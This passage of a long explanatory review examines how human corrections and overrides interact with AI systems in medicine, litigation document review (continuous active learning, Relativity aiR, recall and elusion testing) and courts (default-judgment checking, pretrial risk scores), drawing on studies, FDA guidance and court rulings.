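The second paper also reports a benefit from human correction. One model had a false positive rate of 20%, and simulated users stopped half of its errors from becoming labels. Another model had a stricter threshold and a false positive rate of 10%, and its errors were not corrected. Both put roughly the same number of wrong labels into the first update, but the corrected model deteriorated less over the years. However, the simulated users corrected a random half of the errors, whereas real clinicians are more likely to miss the convincing ones.

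Patient outcomes can also make a correct prediction look wrong. If a program correctly warns of a dangerous infection and doctors treat it in time, the patient recovers and the warning looks like a false alarm. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2021) deals with this problem, in which a risk score changes the outcomes that developers later use to build its replacement. Checking labels against outcomes therefore works better for a diagnosis, such as the scar on the CT scan, than for a prediction of something doctors act to prevent.

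*AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) provides more recent evidence, from language models. Researchers repeatedly trained models on AI-written discharge summaries and had physicians edit the results until they were acceptable. The first-generation model, trained on real summaries, already produced text that needed heavy editing, with an average edit distance of 56.8%. The paper reports that as the summaries got worse, physicians had to rewrite more than 85% of the text, and software that needs that much correction is hardly worth using. Retraining a model on its own output is a harsher test than most hospitals would face, because their clinicians fix at least some errors before signing.

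### Finding the errors that clinicians accepted

The most direct remedy is to have clinicians who haven't seen the model's output label a random sample of cases, which has to include cases where the original clinician accepted the output. In the example, clinicians accepted 9,400 outputs, of which 400 were wrong. Reviewing only the 600 corrected cases would reveal none of these errors, while a random 500 of the accepted cases would contain about 21. That is enough to show that the stored labels have a problem, and perhaps that many of the errors involve old scars.

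*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) discusses the related practice of using one AI system to produce training labels for another. It recommends recording the source of every label and including AI-labelled cases in random audits. For companies that argue AI labels can replace clinicians' labels, it proposes training a second model on the same cases with labels from clinicians or independent reviewers, then comparing the two models. None of the clinical studies it cites made such a comparison prospectively with measures independent of the AI that produced the labels.

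*Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026) proposes tagging every record that AI influenced and pausing retraining when the share of such records gets too high. No hospital is known to do this. The threshold is hard to set, and clinicians may see the tags as surveillance of their judgment.

Developers can also discard suspicious labels automatically. Adam and colleagues found that simple rules for doing this slowed the damage in their simulations, and that more elaborate methods were sometimes not worth the extra effort. Automatic rules are cheaper than a clinician's second opinion, but they can discard rare cases that the model most needs to learn from.

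### What FDA expects before an update

In the United States, a company that retrains a medical device on clinicians' edits may need FDA's approval for the new version, unless the change falls under a predetermined change control plan that FDA has authorized. FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device. Its current guidance on these plans, from August 2025, covers the three main routes to market: 510(k) for devices similar to an existing one, De Novo for new types of low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest.

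The core of the plan is the modification protocol, whose four parts cover how the company will manage its data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and deliver the update to users. All changes must stay within the device's intended use, according to Healthcare Dive's account of the earlier version of the guidance.

*FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), by two lawyers at Ballard Spahr, summarizes the testing that the guidance calls for. The company should test the updated model on data from several sites that it has kept separate from development, and apply the plan's acceptance criteria. It should also check that performance has not dropped in areas the update was not meant to change. After release, it should monitor the device in real use and have criteria for going back to the previous version.

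The maker of the pneumonia program could write a plan to retrain it on corrected cases so that it mislabels fewer old scars as pneumonia. Before releasing the update, the company would test it on X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training data. The updated program would have to mislabel fewer scars than the old version and detect pneumonia at least as reliably. If it failed either test, the company would keep using the old version. The plan would not cover retraining the program to detect lung cancer, because that would change its intended use.

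Separate test data protects patients only if its labels are right. If the company took the test labels from signed records, a version that had learned to repeat errors that clinicians missed could pass, and a more accurate one could fail. Independent labelling is therefore even more important for the test set than for the training data. The test set is also much smaller, so it costs less to label.

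The guidance is not legally binding, and FDA allows companies to meet the law's requirements in other ways. It also applies only to software that counts as a medical device. US law excludes some software functions from that definition, so a scribe that only drafts notes may not count as one. If so, its developer could train on raw edits and release the resulting model without any of these tests.

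By November 2024, the FDA had authorized change control plans through all three routes but no device that keeps adapting on its own, according to Healthcare Dive. Regulators elsewhere may adopt similar plans. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalized principles for them in August 2026, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society article *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

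Rules for devices built on generative AI are less settled. In an August discussion paper, FDA (2026) asked how to evaluate such devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. The paper has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. AI is also among the agency's priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor's (2026) *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*.

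## Lawyers' relevance decisions in litigation document review

Document review software can retrain on lawyers' relevance decisions within minutes, dozens of times in the same case, whereas a medical device maker may take months to turn clinicians' edits into a new version of its model.

During the discovery stage of an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other. The responding side must find the documents that fit the request, hold back any that are privileged (such as confidential legal advice) and hand over the rest. Its lawyer certifies that the response is based on a reasonable inquiry. The search doesn't have to be perfect, because courts weigh the cost of searching further against what more documents would add to the case, a principle called proportionality.

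A company may have a million emails to search. In technology-assisted review, lawyers mark some of them as relevant or not relevant, and a classifier trained on those marks ranks or sorts the rest.

### Continuous active learning

The best-studied version is continuous active learning, which Cormack and Grossman (2014) describe in *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery*. It works like this:

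1. The lawyers run a keyword search and mark a first batch of the results, the seed set. In the paper's experiments this was 1,000 documents.
2. The software trains a classifier on the marks and scores every document in the collection by how likely it is to be relevant.
3. The lawyers mark the highest-scoring documents that nobody has marked yet.
4. The software adds the new marks to the training set, discards the old classifier and trains another.
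5. The lawyers and the software repeat steps 2 to 4 until the lawyers decide that they have found enough.

A lawyer who marks a high-scoring document as irrelevant corrects the ranking, and the correction also affects the scores of other documents in the same case. Suppose the request concerns the shredding of documents, and the first ranking includes emails from staff who plan to "shred" on a ski trip. Once a lawyer marks a few of these as irrelevant, the next classifier will give lower scores to other emails about snow.

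As the review goes on, fewer of the top-ranked documents are relevant. The lawyers can use this decline to judge how much work finding more would take, but when to stop is a legal decision about proportionality. Cormack and Grossman's *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (2015) presents a later version that needs only a short query or a single relevant document to start.

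### Recall, precision and elusion

In document review, recall is the share of all relevant documents that the review finds, and precision is the share of selected documents that are relevant. Lawyers can work out precision from their own marks, but not recall, because they don't know how many relevant documents remain among those they never opened.

Reviewers are poor judges of how many of the relevant documents they have found. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a 1985 experiment in which paralegals searched with keywords until they believed they had found 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20%.

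An elusion test estimates the elusion rate, which is the share of relevant documents among those the review left out. The lawyers draw a random sample of the left-out documents and count the relevant ones.

Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers review the 100,000 that software selected and find 40,000 relevant, a precision of 40%. They then sample 2,000 of the other 900,000 and find 10 relevant documents, an elusion rate of 0.5%. That implies about 4,500 missed documents and a recall of 40,000/44,500, or about 90%.

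Ten documents are a small basis for that figure. The 95% confidence interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.24% to 0.92%, so the review may have missed between 2,200 and 8,300 relevant documents, and recall could be between 83% and 95%. A sample of 8,000 with the same elusion rate would narrow the range for recall to between 87% and 93%.

The interval accounts only for sampling error and is calculated as if every relevance mark were correct. The elusion test doesn't sample the 60,000 documents that the lawyers opened and rejected. If they wrongly rejected 5,000 of those, recall would be about 81%, but the test result would not change.

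### The TREC comparison

Many lawyers thought reading every document was the most reliable method, even if it was expensive. Grossman and Cormack tested that belief with data from the 2009 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation hosted by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The evaluation used 836,165 emails and attachments from the collapsed energy company Enron, and lawyers had written mock requests for documents in this collection.

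A University of Waterloo team handled four of the requests, and H5, a legal search company, handled a fifth. For each request, they reviewed between 0.5% and 4.1% of the collection by hand. Law students and professional reviewers had marked a sample of about 7,000 documents per request, and Grossman and Cormack used those marks to estimate how well the reviewers would have done if they had read the whole collection.

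| Request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destroying or keeping documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
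| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Technology-assisted review's advantage in average precision was far too large to be due to chance, but its advantage in average recall was not statistically significant. It found about as many relevant documents while returning much less irrelevant material and requiring a fraction of the reading.

Many of the reviewers' misses were plain mistakes. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that reviewers had rejected and judged 137 relevant under any reasonable reading, including an email whose sender would be "shredding 'till 11am". They considered only seven debatable.

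The comparison was not neutral. Cormack had worked on the Waterloo entry, and he and his coauthor chose Waterloo and H5 from the eleven teams because those two seemed most likely to beat manual review. The results therefore show that the technology can beat manual review, but they are little evidence of how an average product would perform. H5's method also didn't use machine learning.

The scores also need careful interpretation because TREC counted the reviewers' marks as correct unless a team appealed and a senior lawyer, the "topic authority", overruled them. The reviewers could therefore lose points only where a team disagreed with them. Grossman and Cormack reply that this method raised the reviewers' scores, since errors that nobody appealed counted as correct.

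### Who decides what is relevant

Experienced reviewers often disagree about whether a document is relevant, so a topic authority makes the final decision. Researchers measure agreement between two reviewers as overlap, the number of documents both mark relevant divided by the number at least one marks relevant. If one reviewer marks four documents and the other marks three, with two in common, the overlap is 2/5, or 40%.

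Grossman and Cormack calculated overlaps from a study in which two professional teams re-reviewed 5,000 documents from a government inquiry into the merger of Verizon and MCI. Each team's overlap was 28.1% with the other and about 16% with the company's original production. One team's recall was 77.1% when a senior Verizon litigator settled the teams' disagreements, and 48.8% when measured against the original production.

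A recall of 90% in a lawsuit therefore means that the review found 90% of the documents that the responding side's lawyers consider relevant. The opposing side might read the request more broadly, but it gets only the documents that those lawyers chose to hand over.

### Choosing what to train on

Many companies cited the 2011 study in support of products that trained their classifiers in other ways. Cormack and Grossman's 2014 paper compared continuous active learning with two of these other methods. In simple active learning, lawyers mark the documents that the classifier is least certain about, then stop training and review the resulting list. In simple passive learning, they typically train the classifier on a random sample.

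The researchers simulated reviews of eight collections, four from TREC and four from real legal matters, and counted how many documents lawyers would have to mark to reach 75% recall. The table shows the counts for four of the eight collections, in thousands of documents.

| Collection | Continuous | Uncertain documents, training stopped at 2,000 | Uncertain documents, best stopping point | Random documents, best stopping point |
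|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 6 | 237 | 7 | 56 |
| Financial forecasts | 6 | 43 | 6 | 99 |
| Legal matter A | 11 | 210 | 12 | 85 |
| Legal matter C | 4 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

Training on documents the model is uncertain about can almost match the continuous method, but only if the lawyers stop training at the right moment, which nobody can identify until afterwards. Random training took more work in all eight collections. It works poorly when relevant documents are rare. For the financial forecasts, a random seed set of 1,000 documents contained only two relevant ones, and starting the continuous method from that set raised the effort from 6,000 documents to 637,000.

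The simulation left out a lawyer's fatigue and changes of mind, and for the TREC collections it took its relevance decisions from Waterloo's own 2009 entry. In the real legal matters, any document the original reviewers never opened counted as irrelevant, so a method got no credit for finding relevant documents they had missed. At most 3.92% of the documents in any collection were relevant, and Cormack and Grossman expect a smaller advantage where relevant documents are more common.

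The stored marks contained errors. In legal matter A, only 31% of the documents that the simulated lawyer marked as relevant met the final standard, yet the continuous method reached 75% recall after 11,000 documents. These experiments suggest that one fallible reviewer is enough to train the ranking, though some lawyers had argued that a senior partner should mark the training set. The reviewer's mistakes still affect which documents the other side receives.

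### What courts accept and what parties must disclose

A court first approved the technology in 2012, in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Andrew Peck, then a magistrate judge in New York, cited the 2011 study and described the goal as higher recall and precision at a cost proportionate to the value of the case. Grossman and Cormack's *Selected Court Citations* reproduces the passage. In 2015, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a responding party use the technology.

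How much that party must disclose is less settled. *Rio Tinto* described earlier decisions as split where the parties had not agreed on transparency. Two 2026 rulings from the same California federal district, made within days of each other, still differ on the question.

In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, an antitrust case, LinkedIn used 25 search strings to narrow its files to 204,444 documents. Relativity aiR, a language-model tool, then made the final relevance decisions, and people checked samples from each category. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, error rates and the number of human checkers, but Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied their request. According to the passages quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant's Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026), the case's existing order on electronic documents required LinkedIn to disclose only that it was using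 technology-assisted review, and the plaintiffs had offered "mere speculation" instead of a specific deficiency.

The plaintiffs must find evidence that documents are missing before they can see the figures that would show it. Only LinkedIn has the documents needed to measure elusion, as ComplexDiscovery points out in *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*. Even an elusion test on the 204,444 documents would miss any relevant ones that the search strings had already removed. In one real matter from the 2014 study, a 46-term keyword query captured only 26% of the relevant documents. Beeler did order the two sides to discuss the strings, and said evidence that they were too narrow might have changed her view.

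The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and nobody in the case challenged the AI's authority to make the final decisions.

The court in *FTC v. Uber* required more than Beeler had in the order she signed two days earlier. After the Federal Trade Commission objected to the scope of Uber's production, the court ordered a random sample of the training documents that Uber's reviewers had marked as non-responsive. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026) explain in *When the AI Is the Reviewer* that the sample would give insight into how Uber had trained the system. An elusion rate can't give that insight because it depends on the same lawyers' idea of relevance.

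Parties can also agree to disclose more than a court would order. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, they agreed to disclose every prompt used in AI review and to send a marked-up version of any change within three business days. They also agreed to sample the documents that the AI excluded, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points, which takes about 2,400 documents by the usual formula. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) lists these terms, along with an expected elusion rate of no more than 3%.

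That ceiling still allows a party to miss many relevant documents. In the example with a million documents, an elusion rate of 3% would mean 27,000 missed documents and a recall of 60%. In seven of the eight collections from the 2014 study, fewer than 3% of documents were relevant, so a party that produced nothing would have met the ceiling. An agreement that set a minimum recall would avoid this problem.

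Courts have not settled whether lawyers must reveal their prompts. Berman and colleagues recommend treating prompts as attorney work product, which the other side generally can't demand. Expert witnesses' prompts have less protection. In May 2026, a magistrate judge in Connecticut ordered the plaintiff in a case against Shell to disclose the prompts its expert had used to select documents for closer study. The district court has stayed that order while it considers an objection, according to Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness's AI Prompts* (2026).

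### Rewriting the instructions

LinkedIn's lawyers did not train a classifier on marked documents. Law firms have long written guides, sometimes running to dozens of pages, that tell human reviewers what counts as relevant. *Beyond the Bar* describes an early test in a live legal matter that gave GPT-4 such a guide as its prompt. Relativity aiR works similarly. For each document, it returns a recommendation, the passages it relies on, a rationale and an argument against its own conclusion.

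Lawyers correct a language model by marking a sample of documents, comparing their marks with its decisions, rewriting its instructions and running it again. Suppose a request covers the destruction of documents, and the model marks as irrelevant the automatic warnings that tell employees to delete emails because their mailbox is nearly full. At TREC, the topic authority counted such warnings as relevant. A lawyer would add a sentence to the instructions stating that requests to delete emails count. If she were using continuous active learning, she would mark a few warnings as relevant, and the next classifier would move similar ones up the list.

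Her colleagues can read that sentence in a way they can't read a classifier's reasons. But it may bring in thousands of messages with instructions in the footer to delete them if received by mistake. She therefore has to recheck documents the system previously got right and estimate recall on held-out ones.

The most detailed recent comparison began with a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, which used 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. An expert reviewed a random sample of 1,000 and found 73 relevant. Measured against the expert's decisions, Relativity aiR had a recall of 87.7%, compared with 64.4% for a review that combined Relativity's older active-learning classifier with a 24-person team, as Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR*. Relativity promotes the study in *Putting Gen AI to the Test*, citing about 98% less attorney review time.

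Redgrave shared its data, and Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalyzed it in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*. They object that the two recall figures measure different things. The older process produced a document only if the classifier selected it and a junior lawyer then agreed, while aiR's selections counted without this check. The junior lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, so no software could have achieved a recall much above 66% if its selections also needed their approval.

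| Who makes the final decision | Recall with aiR | Recall with the older classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Junior lawyers | 59.5% | 64.4% |
| The software | 87.7% | 97.2% |

To reach the 97.2%, the older process would have had to hand over all 34,409 documents that the classifier put forward, about three quarters of the collection. By the expert's standard, fewer than one in ten of them were relevant. Cormack and Grossman accept that the cost of reviewing so many would probably be disproportionate.

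Their better alternative, a version of continuous active learning that trains on a fixed sample, roughly matched aiR when trained on 2,000 documents marked by the junior lawyers. Marking 2,000 documents instead of 34,409 is a 94% reduction, so most of the saving that Relativity advertises may not require a language model. The classifier also lets lawyers choose how far down the ranking to go, whereas aiR offered only two usable settings, liberal and strict.

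Cormack and Grossman are independent of Relativity, but they developed the methods that perform well in their analysis. aiR does better on their overlap figures, where its strict setting reached 42.1% overlap with the expert, compared with 36.1% for the classifier and 32.2% for the lawyers who had trained the classifier. The expert's sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so chance could explain much of the difference. The study covers one legal matter and one set of prompts, which Redgrave keeps confidential, and Relativity would not disclose enough about its prices to compare costs.

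### Starting the next case

Lawyers' relevance decisions seldom help in a new case, because they record only what was relevant to one request. An email about football is relevant in a gambling dispute but not in a pipeline dispute. Continuous active learning discards each classifier even within a case, and a new case starts with a new seed set.

In a class action filed against Cigna in 2023, a *Stipulated Order Regarding the Collection and Production of Documents* (2025) let the company reuse the search terms, date ranges and review protocol from another case. The parties still agreed to discuss extra search terms for the new plaintiffs.

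Written instructions are easier to reuse than marks, because a lawyer can keep the paragraph on mailbox warnings and delete the one on football. Neither Redgrave's study nor the reanalysis tested whether instructions refined in one case improve recall in the next. The corrections also don't improve the underlying model, because documents submitted to aiR are not used to train models, according to Relativity's documentation as reported by ComplexDiscovery. A lawyer who doesn't save her revised prompt will therefore have to make the same corrections again.

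## Court decisions made with AI advice

Researchers have tested AI advice on court decisions, such as whether to grant a debt collector's claim or release a defendant before trial. People in these tests could override the advice but could not correct the software, whereas document review software retrains on lawyers' decisions.

### Debt cases that nobody contests

A company that buys unpaid debts can sue the debtors. If a debtor doesn't respond, the company can ask for a default judgment, which may allow it to take money from the debtor's wages. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so court staff usually have to catch any errors in the company's papers. The staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year and spend about four minutes on each. A file averages about 55 pages, and they have to check it against more than a dozen legal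 requirements.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* begins with an audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Three law students checked each file against written guidelines, and the majority view on each requirement counted as correct. The audit found that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have fixed before judgment. At the court's volume, 4% would mean about 1,200 wrongful judgments a year. But the 4% is based on seven or eight cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 8%.

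The researchers then built a program called the Default Assistant. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages and has GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, copy the quotes and tables that matter. Ordinary code checks that each passage appears in the file and discards any that don't. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and cites the remaining passages in a short explanation. The reviewer can click on a citation to open the original page with the passage highlighted.

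### The trial with law students

To test the assistant, the researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without it. Both groups had the same files, a checklist of seven requirements and up to ten minutes per case. Each group produced 204 evaluations of cases the developers had held out.

With the assistant, the students' average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%. (The paper's headline figure of 6.0% is the relative increase.) The time they spent on each requirement fell by 12.8 seconds, or 25.9%. Both differences were statistically significant.

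| Requirement | Defects in 204 evaluations | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date proven and claim filed in time | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance proven | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address proven | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Every sale of the debt proven | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Debtor's agreement to the debt shown | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
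| Valid sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The assistant helped most with payment dates, balances and addresses. Without it, the students had to search many pages for these details, which took longer than checking a highlighted quote.

Students who used the assistant scored higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. The average difference was only about one percentage point, or roughly 14 of 1,428 decisions, and the researchers did not show that it was statistically significant. The trial is therefore good evidence that the assistant helps students, but weak evidence that students using the assistant do better than the assistant alone.

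The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They relied on it too much in only a few cases for each requirement, and the benefit from accepting its correct recommendations outweighed the harm from accepting wrong ones.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because defects were rare. Only 89 of the 1,428 decisions involved one, so a clerk who approved everything without opening a file would have been right 93.8% of the time, about as often as the students with the assistant. It is more informative to count how many defects each group caught and how often it objected to something that was fine. The paper's precision and recall figures imply these approximate totals:

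| | Students alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Mistaken objections, out of 1,339 | 144 | 76 |

Most of the accuracy gain therefore came from fewer mistaken objections. Avoiding these is useful because each could delay a valid claim, but it does little for people who face wrongful judgments. Of the 11 evaluations with a defect serious enough to prevent any judgment, students rejected eight without the assistant and nine with it. The clearest benefit for debtors was in checking the amount requested, where students caught 11 of 18 defects without the assistant and 17 with it.

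Court staff might benefit in a different way from the students, by catching more defects. The students objected readily even without help, whereas the court had rejected none of a random sample of 92 requests, six of which had defects that should have prevented a judgment. Staff have more experience than the students and would use the assistant for months instead of an afternoon, but they have less time for each case and no checklist of this kind. Under that pressure, they might accept its mistakes more often. The researchers are planning a year-long study at the court.

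The trial website saved the students' decisions but did not use them to update the assistant. Even if a student noticed that the assistant had picked the wrong payment date, it could make the same mistake in the next file. Engineers could correct such an error by rewriting the instructions for that requirement. They would also have to rewrite instructions whenever the court changed its rules, and several of its judges are already considering a stricter reading of the hearsay requirements. The researchers warn that this work could discourage a court from changing its rules.

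### Why release decisions are hard to score

In a debt case, researchers can reread the file to find out whether the reviewer was right. When a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, the right answer depends partly on what the defendant would do if released, which nobody can observe if the judge detains the defendant.

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them (15%) miss a court date or commit a new crime. A program would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, 9 of whom got into trouble. The judge detained the other 10, so their outcomes are unknown. If none of those 10 would have got into trouble, the program's rate would be 9 in 80 (11%), better than the judge's. If all of them would have, it would be 19 in 80 (24%), worse than the judge's.

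Researchers can't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, which is known as the selective labels problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) point out in *Man and Machine* that the judge may have detained them because of something that isn't in the data, so it may be wrong to assume they would have behaved like released defendants with the same criminal record.

The problem also makes a log of judges' corrections one-sided. If a judge releases someone the program rated as dangerous, the outcome will eventually show whether the override was a mistake. But if the judge detains someone the program rated as safe, no one can find out whether that person would have come back to court. A program retrained on the outcomes would have the same gap in its data.

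When chance largely determines which judge gets a case, strict and lenient judges handle similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate what happens when a court releases people whom a strict judge would detain. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that used this approach. It estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without increasing detention, or reduce detention by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

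### Overrides by 62 judges

Kleinberg and colleagues only simulated the use of their algorithm, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges who saw risk scores when making decisions. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The program added up points for factors such as age, past convictions and current charges, and converted the totals into scores from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for defendants with the highest score for risk of new crime. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

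A judge may override the program because she disagrees about who is risky or because she wants to release more people in general. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the program at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they estimated what would have happened if the court had released the 85% with the lowest scores. The measure for each judge is

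Δ = (misconduct rate among those the judge released) − (misconduct rate among those the program would have released)

where misconduct means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A judge who ranked defendants exactly as the program did would have a Δ of zero, however lenient she was.

The program's misconduct rate has to include people whom judges detained. To estimate it, the researchers took all defendants below a given score. For each of the 62 judges, they plotted the misconduct rate among the defendants released against the share released. They drew a line through these points and extended it to a release rate of 100%. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the line did not have to extend far for those groups.

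The researchers estimated that 90% of the judges did worse than the program. On average, the judges' decisions raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points compared with following the program at the same release rate. The other 10%, about six judges, did better. The estimates changed little when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes, or the estimated social cost of each kind of misconduct.

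The study also estimates that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by picking defendants at random. That figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14.1 points, so the true share could be from about 40% to nearly 100%.

The result depends heavily on the method. When the researchers ignored the differences between judges and tried every possible assumption about detained defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the program could be anything from 0% to 98%. Every judge in the study received the program's advice, so the results don't show whether judges would have done better or worse without it.

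### What separated the better overrides

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into two groups to find out what the better judges did differently. The better group contained every judge whose probability of doing worse than the program was below 90%. This definition is loose, so some judges in that group were probably no better than the program. On average, though, the group's misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the program's, while the other group's was 3.5 points higher.

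The groups overrode the program about equally often and gave similar weight to the facts it used, such as past convictions. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

The researchers looked at private information, meaning facts the judge had but the program didn't use. The judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Besides the scores, the report described the charges in detail and stated whether the defendant had a home and a telephone. In about 10% of cases, a pretrial officer had added a warning, for example that the defendant might threaten a victim.

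The weaker judges were less likely than the better judges to release people with no telephone or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct well. They were more likely to release people with an officer's warning or a charge of violence against an adult, both of which did predict it. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges put more weight on mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, and less on race.

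The weaker judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After they handled the case of a person arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The better judges' release rate hardly changed. Across all judges, misconduct among released defendants did not fall noticeably after such a case, so the extra detentions seem to have achieved little.

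The gap may partly reflect the conditions judges set, not only better prediction. The better judges ordered drug or alcohol conditions 9.3 percentage points more often and supervision 12.8 points more often, while the weaker judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it more often will see less misconduct among her defendants, even if she is no better at predicting who is risky.

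Angelova and colleagues suggest helping judges improve by giving them regular feedback on released defendants who got into trouble, and improving the software by adding the private information that the better judges used. A court that recorded the reason for each override could also test which reasons were worth acting on.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, so they did not have to rely on differences between judges as a substitute for an experiment. The assessment is a risk score used in many American courts. It combines age with eight other factors, mostly past convictions and missed court dates, and comes with a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang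 and colleagues, 2020) reports that a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the score only if the number was even.

The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. Defence lawyers sometimes also told the judge how long the defendant had lived in the area and whether they had a job or family there, none of which the score uses.

The table shows what happened in 1,891 cases from the trial's first year.

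| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new crime | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |
| Cash bail | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) |

Nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have committed no crime on a signature bond. But the difference between the groups can still be worked out, as Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) show in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* Chance formed the two groups, so each should contain about the same share, G, of people who would commit no crime on a signature bond. Some of them received one, and the rest received unnecessary bail:

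unnecessary bail = G − (signature bond, no new crime)

Subtracting one group's figure from the other's cancels out G. Signature bonds without a new crime were 0.7 percentage points more common with the score, so unnecessary bail must have been 0.7 points less common. Signature bonds followed by a new crime were 1.1 points less common. Together, errors were just under two points less common with the score, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

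Ben-Michael and colleagues analyzed a slightly updated version of the data and found that the score did not significantly change the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or violent crimes. It had some influence on the decisions, which differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the score and 24.5% with it. Both papers use interim data.

The design may also have hidden part of the effect, because the judge alternated between cases with and without the score. If using the score changed how the judge thought about defendants, decisions in the cases without it would change too, and the two groups would look more alike. Wang and Baiocchi note in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) that neither analysis models this carry-over. Imai and colleagues tested for it and found none, but acknowledged that their test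 might have missed it. The omission is common, as only 51 of the 274 trials of algorithmic advice that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed dealt with repeated use.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well the score would have done. Even so, they found that following every recommendation would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed.

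This does not necessarily contradict the finding that most judges do worse than a program, because the two studies measured different things. Angelova and colleagues set the program to release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Dane County researchers used the program's recommendations unchanged, and it recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, compared with about 25% for the judge. A program can rank defendants well and still make recommendations that are too strict. The studies also covered different programs and courts.

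### Reasons for overriding an accurate prediction

How strict a recommendation should be depends on how bad each kind of error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues let ℓ stand for the harm of one unnecessary bail decision, relative to the harm of releasing one person who then gets into trouble. For a defendant who has a probability p of getting into trouble, bail has an expected cost of ℓ(1 − p) and release has an expected cost of p. Bail is the better choice only if

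p > ℓ/(1 + ℓ)

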